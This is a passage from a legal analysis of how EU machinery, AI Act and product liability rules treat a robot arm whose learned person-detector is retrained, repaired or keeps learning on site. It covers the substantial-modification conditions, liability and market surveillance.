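The experiments on forgetting support certifying one fixed version, because a small amount of training can destroy performance that nobody was trying to change. Frequent updates also leave too little time to gather evidence for level d. With 500 arms in use, a manufacturer needs 250 days without a miss to support that level. If it releases four versions a year, each runs for about 91 days, which is enough for level c at most. But the same arithmetic also weakens the case for certifying a fixed version, because repeating a test of 50,000 approaches gives the same result every time, and that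 result falls far short of level d.

Certifying fixed limits around a learning system avoids most of these problems if conventional sensors enforce the limits. If further learning makes the gripping model worse at holding a casting, the factory loses output, but the calculated braking distance and the scanner's failure rate stay the same. The arm could still approach its limits more often, so the manufacturer should monitor how often the protective stop operates. If a limit depends on a learned detector, that detector is as difficult to test as any other learned safety function.

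The evidence supports requiring change plans approved in advance to include replay of old training data, a separate threshold for each posture, and a comparison of the versions before and after the update on every recording. Such a plan would catch losses as large as those in the robot experiments. It could not show that either version reaches level d, so the notified body would be approving a rule that the detector must not get worse, but would not know precisely how good it was to begin with.

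Continuing to assess machines in use, as some propose, is the only realistic way to record 25 million approaches, since 500 arms would together record 100,000 a day. Every arm would still need a conventional sensor to detect approaches that the learned function misses. The published miss rates are a good reason to let that sensor provide the protection for now, as those who would exclude learned protective functions recommend.

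## When does a change after sale require a new assessment?

Retraining the robot arm's detector makes most of its test results out of date, but that alone does not oblige anyone to reassess an arm already in use. The Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment for machines already sold only after a "substantial modification". The definition suits mechanical changes, such as fitting a heavier gripper, much better than changes to a learned model.

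### The conditions in Article 3(16)

Under the European Union's definition, a change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone or something changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after it has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
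- The hazard or risk requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

Retraining is clearly a change by digital means, but whether it increases a risk can be harder to decide. If a retrained detector misses fewer people overall but more of those who are kneeling, the phrase "an existing risk" suggests that the greater danger to kneeling people could count as an increase. But the Regulation does not specify how finely to divide risks.

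The last condition excludes most changes to a learned model. Suppose someone speeds up the arm so much that it can no longer stop in time. The change is substantial if the arm now needs a light curtain, because an engineer has to connect the curtain to the safety controller. It is not substantial if a fence bolted to the floor is enough, because the controller stays as it was. When a detector has become worse at recognising people who kneel, the obvious remedy is to retrain it or restore the old version, and neither adds a guard or a protective device.

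A lawyer could argue that a program that cross-checks the detector is a new protective device, because the Regulation counts software among safety components. But the condition is met only if the risk "requires" such a device, and restoring the old version would usually be enough. Whoever made the change judges this first, and has an interest in finding a remedy that avoids a new assessment. Orgalim's *Strengthening the New Legislative Framework (NLF)* (2026), a position paper from the association of Europe's technology industries, raises a similar concern about refurbished products, where the company doing the work makes this judgment alone and a mistake could lead to long and expensive court cases.

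### Wider definitions in other texts

The condition about guards and strength was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2023) reproduces. It is also absent from the AI Act and from the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding manual on EU product law. Nannini and colleagues set out the Act's and the Guide's definitions.

| Text | What nobody foresaw | Effect | Further condition |
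|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | A change the manufacturer did not foresee | Compliance with the essential requirements "may be affected" | None |
| Machinery Regulation | A change the manufacturer did not foresee or plan | A new hazard or a greater risk | New guards or devices that alter the safety control system, or measures for stability or strength |
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | A change not foreseen or planned in the first conformity assessment | Effect on compliance with the high-risk requirements, or a different intended purpose | None |
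| Blue Guide, on software | A change to functions, type or performance that the first risk assessment did not anticipate | A different hazard or a greater risk | Somebody makes the product available or puts it into service |

Under the 2021 wording, almost any unforeseen retraining of the detector would have counted as a substantial modification, because any retraining might make the detector perform worse. A factory could have needed a notified body's assessment each time it adapted the detector to its own overalls. The final text spares factories and repair firms that expense, but it leaves out the changes that matter most for a learned protective device.

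The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification suits the detector better. An unforeseen change is substantial if it makes the detector miss so many people that the detector no longer meets the Act's accuracy requirement, regardless of how the problem would be fixed. However, the Act's rule on reassessment has not covered machinery since July 2026.

Article 17 of the Machinery Regulation keeps some of the wider wording. It treats importers and distributors as the manufacturer if they modify a product already on the market so that compliance "might be affected". A dealer that retrains the detector before delivery could therefore become the manufacturer, while a factory that makes the same change a week later probably would not. The difference has some justification, since a dealer supplies machines to other people, but the workers beside the arm face the same risk in both cases.

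### Four changes to the same arm

Eight months after the sale, the manufacturer installs the version retrained on people carrying boxes. If it planned this update before the sale, the update is not a substantial modification, even if the new version turns out to be worse, because the definition covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee. The company is still the manufacturer and must still correct arms that do not conform. An unplanned emergency update would probably not be a substantial modification either, because it would seldom require a new guard.

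An unplanned repair can count as a substantial modification. Suppose the arm's camera breaks after four years, and a repair firm fits another model with a wider lens. People look smaller in the image, so the detector misses more of them. The repair is not substantial if a different lens solves the problem, but if the arm now needs a laser scanner connected to its safety controller, the repair is substantial and Article 18 makes the repair firm the manufacturer.

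The firm must then carry out the conformity assessment and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the arm conforms. It needs a notified body if the detector has self-evolving behaviour. It also needs technical documentation, which may have to describe the training data, but Article 18 does not require the original manufacturer to share its documentation. If the arm and the conveyor belong to one assembly and the repair affects only the safety of the arm, the firm is responsible only for the arm.

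In the third case, the factory that owns the arm retrains the detector on images of its own workers in orange overalls. The manufacturer foresaw this change if it supplied a tool for the purpose, but probably not if the factory's engineers altered the model on their own initiative. Either way, if retraining made the detector worse, the factory could usually correct this by restoring the old version, so it would not become the manufacturer. Someone who retrains a robot for private use never becomes the manufacturer, because Article 18 exempts non-professional users.

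The original manufacturer may still be at fault. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to prevent hazardous changes by operators as well as by the machine, so a control system that lets a factory replace the detector without any check may never have complied.

The fourth case is on-site learning. For six months the arm's detector learns mostly from images of an empty floor, and the share of people it misses doubles. The manufacturer planned the learning but not this result. Nannini and colleagues argue that under the AI Act, adaptation is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it, but learning that changes a model's parameters may be one if the first assessment did not cover it. They consider behaviour that nobody anticipated the hardest case. Under the Machinery Regulation, the detector's decline would probably not be a substantial modification even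 if nobody had foreseen it, because restoring an earlier version would correct it.

### A modification that nobody carries out

Even if the decline met every condition, Article 18 would apply only to a natural or legal person that "carries out" the modification, and the arm is neither. Arguing that the manufacturer carried it out by designing the learning stretches the words, because the manufacturer did nothing after the sale. Arguing that the factory did so by switching the learning on also stretches them, because the factory used the arm as intended.

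The Blue Guide's test has a similar problem because it was designed for separate software updates. Nannini and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether anybody makes a product available again when only the machine's behaviour changes. They call the mismatch between separate events and continuous change the "deepest structural tension" in the current rules.

A good reply is that such drift already breaches section 1.2.1. If a machine must not make hazardous changes to itself, an arm that could learn to overlook people did not comply on the day of sale. The manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the detector worked well that day, because the fault was a design that allowed the detector to get worse. Nobody needs to be treated as a new manufacturer, because the original one is already responsible.

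This settles who is responsible, at least on the strict reading of "hazardous", but it does not lead to a new assessment. The duty to correct the arm begins only when the manufacturer has reason to believe something is wrong, which may take months. By contrast, whoever makes a substantial modification must carry out an assessment even if nothing has gone wrong.

The Commission cannot change Article 3 on its own, but it could reduce the problem through the AI requirements it must add to Annex III by August 2028. For example, it could require a machine that learns on site to test each new version before adopting it. This requirement would suit Annex III because it concerns the machine's design, and it would apply even if nobody had "carried out" a modification.

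### Who is liable for an injury

A worker injured by the arm can claim compensation whether or not anyone should have reassessed it. The main EU law on such claims is the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853. According to Nannini and colleagues, it explicitly covers software and AI and imposes strict liability, so the worker must prove that the arm was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for work, such as the factory's castings.

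The new liability Directive applies to products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, and member states must implement it in national law by that date. An arm sold on 10 January 2027 will therefore come under the new liability rules but still under the old Machinery Directive.

Article 7 of the new Directive requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. They also mention substantial modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning, which the Machinery Regulation does not.

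Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. If the arm's manufacturer knows that the detector misses people carrying boxes and does not release an update to correct this, it can be liable.

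| Change to the arm | Who would probably be liable under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Planned update by the manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Repair that requires a new laser scanner | The repair firm, if the work was outside the manufacturer's control |
| Retraining by the factory with the manufacturer's tool | The manufacturer, because it authorised the change |
| Retraining by the factory on its own initiative | Possibly nobody |
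| On-site learning | The manufacturer |

Possibly nobody is liable for the worker's injury, because the Directive uses the definition of substantial modification from product safety law where one exists. If the factory's retraining is not substantial under the Machinery Regulation, the factory does not become liable as a manufacturer. The original manufacturer can argue that the detector was sound when sold and that it had no control over the retraining. The worker can answer that the arm should not have allowed the change. If that argument fails, the worker depends on workplace accident insurance or a claim under national law. The narrow definition was probably meant to spare companies unnecessary assessments, but here it could make compensation harder to get.

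A breach of section 1.2.1 would help the worker considerably, because under Article 10 a court presumes a product defective if it violates binding safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. The worker might obtain the record of the detector's decisions this way. The manufacturer could object that the Machinery Regulation requires this record "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to the authorities, and it is unclear how a court would respond.

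Liability can also encourage manufacturers to monitor their arms, but the incentive is weaker if they cannot insure the risk. Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are withdrawing from AI by adding broad exclusions to their policies, and argue that a system is hard to insure when its risks change faster than insurers can recalculate them.

### What the authorities can do

If market surveillance authorities have sufficient reason to believe that the arm presents a risk, Article 43 of the Machinery Regulation requires them to evaluate it against all the relevant requirements. They do not have to show that anyone modified it. The manufacturer must cooperate and, on a reasoned request, supply the documents needed to demonstrate conformity.

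If the arm does not comply, the authority sets a deadline for corrective action and informs the notified body. The manufacturer must correct every affected arm it has sold in the Union. If it does not, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales, or have the arms withdrawn or recalled. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object to the measure.

Article 45 is especially useful for learned systems because it covers products that present a risk even though they comply. If the parties cannot agree whether a gradual decline in detection counts as a hazardous modification, the authority can still require the manufacturer to remove the risk or recall the arms. It could do the same for a fixed detector that has become unreliable because many factories have changed their lamps.

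Orders under Articles 43 and 45 go only to "economic operators", meaning manufacturers, their authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A factory that retrains its own robot arm is none of these unless the change makes it the manufacturer. Otherwise, only authorities acting under other laws, such as labour inspectorates, could order it to stop using the detector.

The authorities also check few products. In 2024 they checked 102 products per million inhabitants, according to Ashton's *European product act*, a 2026 briefing for the European Parliament. That is about 46,000 products of all kinds in a Union of 450 million people. Orgalim has complained that the authorities concentrate on consumer goods, and wants an EU authority that could check products sold to businesses.

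### The planned European Product Act

The Commission plans to revise the general framework behind EU product laws and the rules on market surveillance in a package called the European Product Act. Ashton expected the proposals in September 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have proposed the Act by early December. Its tracker *Prosperity and competitiveness*, last updated on 7 October, lists the Act as still planned and a related revision of the standardisation rules as proposed.

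In September 2026, Euronews described a draft law that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement (*EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products*). The draft may well be the market surveillance part of the package, but it concerns illegal imports rather than products that change after sale.

The revision of the general framework is more relevant. Ashton notes that an official evaluation in 2022 criticised the current rules for focusing on when a product first goes on the market, although compliance might need to be reassessed as the product changes, for example after repair or recycling. The evaluation was addressing the reuse of products, not machine learning, but the same reasoning applies to a retrained detector.

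Orgalim opposes a new conformity assessment for refurbished products unless there has been a substantial modification, and wants no extra duties when the original manufacturer does the work. That exemption would be risky for learned detectors, because the original manufacturer can also make a detector worse by retraining it. Orgalim also suggests that refurbishers of expensive products should have to assess the work and confirm that they made no substantial modification, which would be more useful. If the same duty applied to software, a factory would at least have to record why it thought its retrained detector needed no new assessment.

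The package may also introduce a digital product passport, an electronic record of a product's compliance information. It could show which version of the detector an arm was running. Orgalim wants the passport to contain only static, non-sensitive data at first, and the Commission to examine whether passports should cover types, batches or individual products. For on-site learning, a passport would be of little use unless it covered an individual arm and the arm kept it up to date.

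Even a quick proposal would not help manufacturers in January 2027, because Parliament and Council would first have to agree on it. Orgalim expects that about thirty product laws would then need amending to match the new framework. Until the EU amends the Machinery Regulation, the definition in Article 3(16) will apply to learned detectors.
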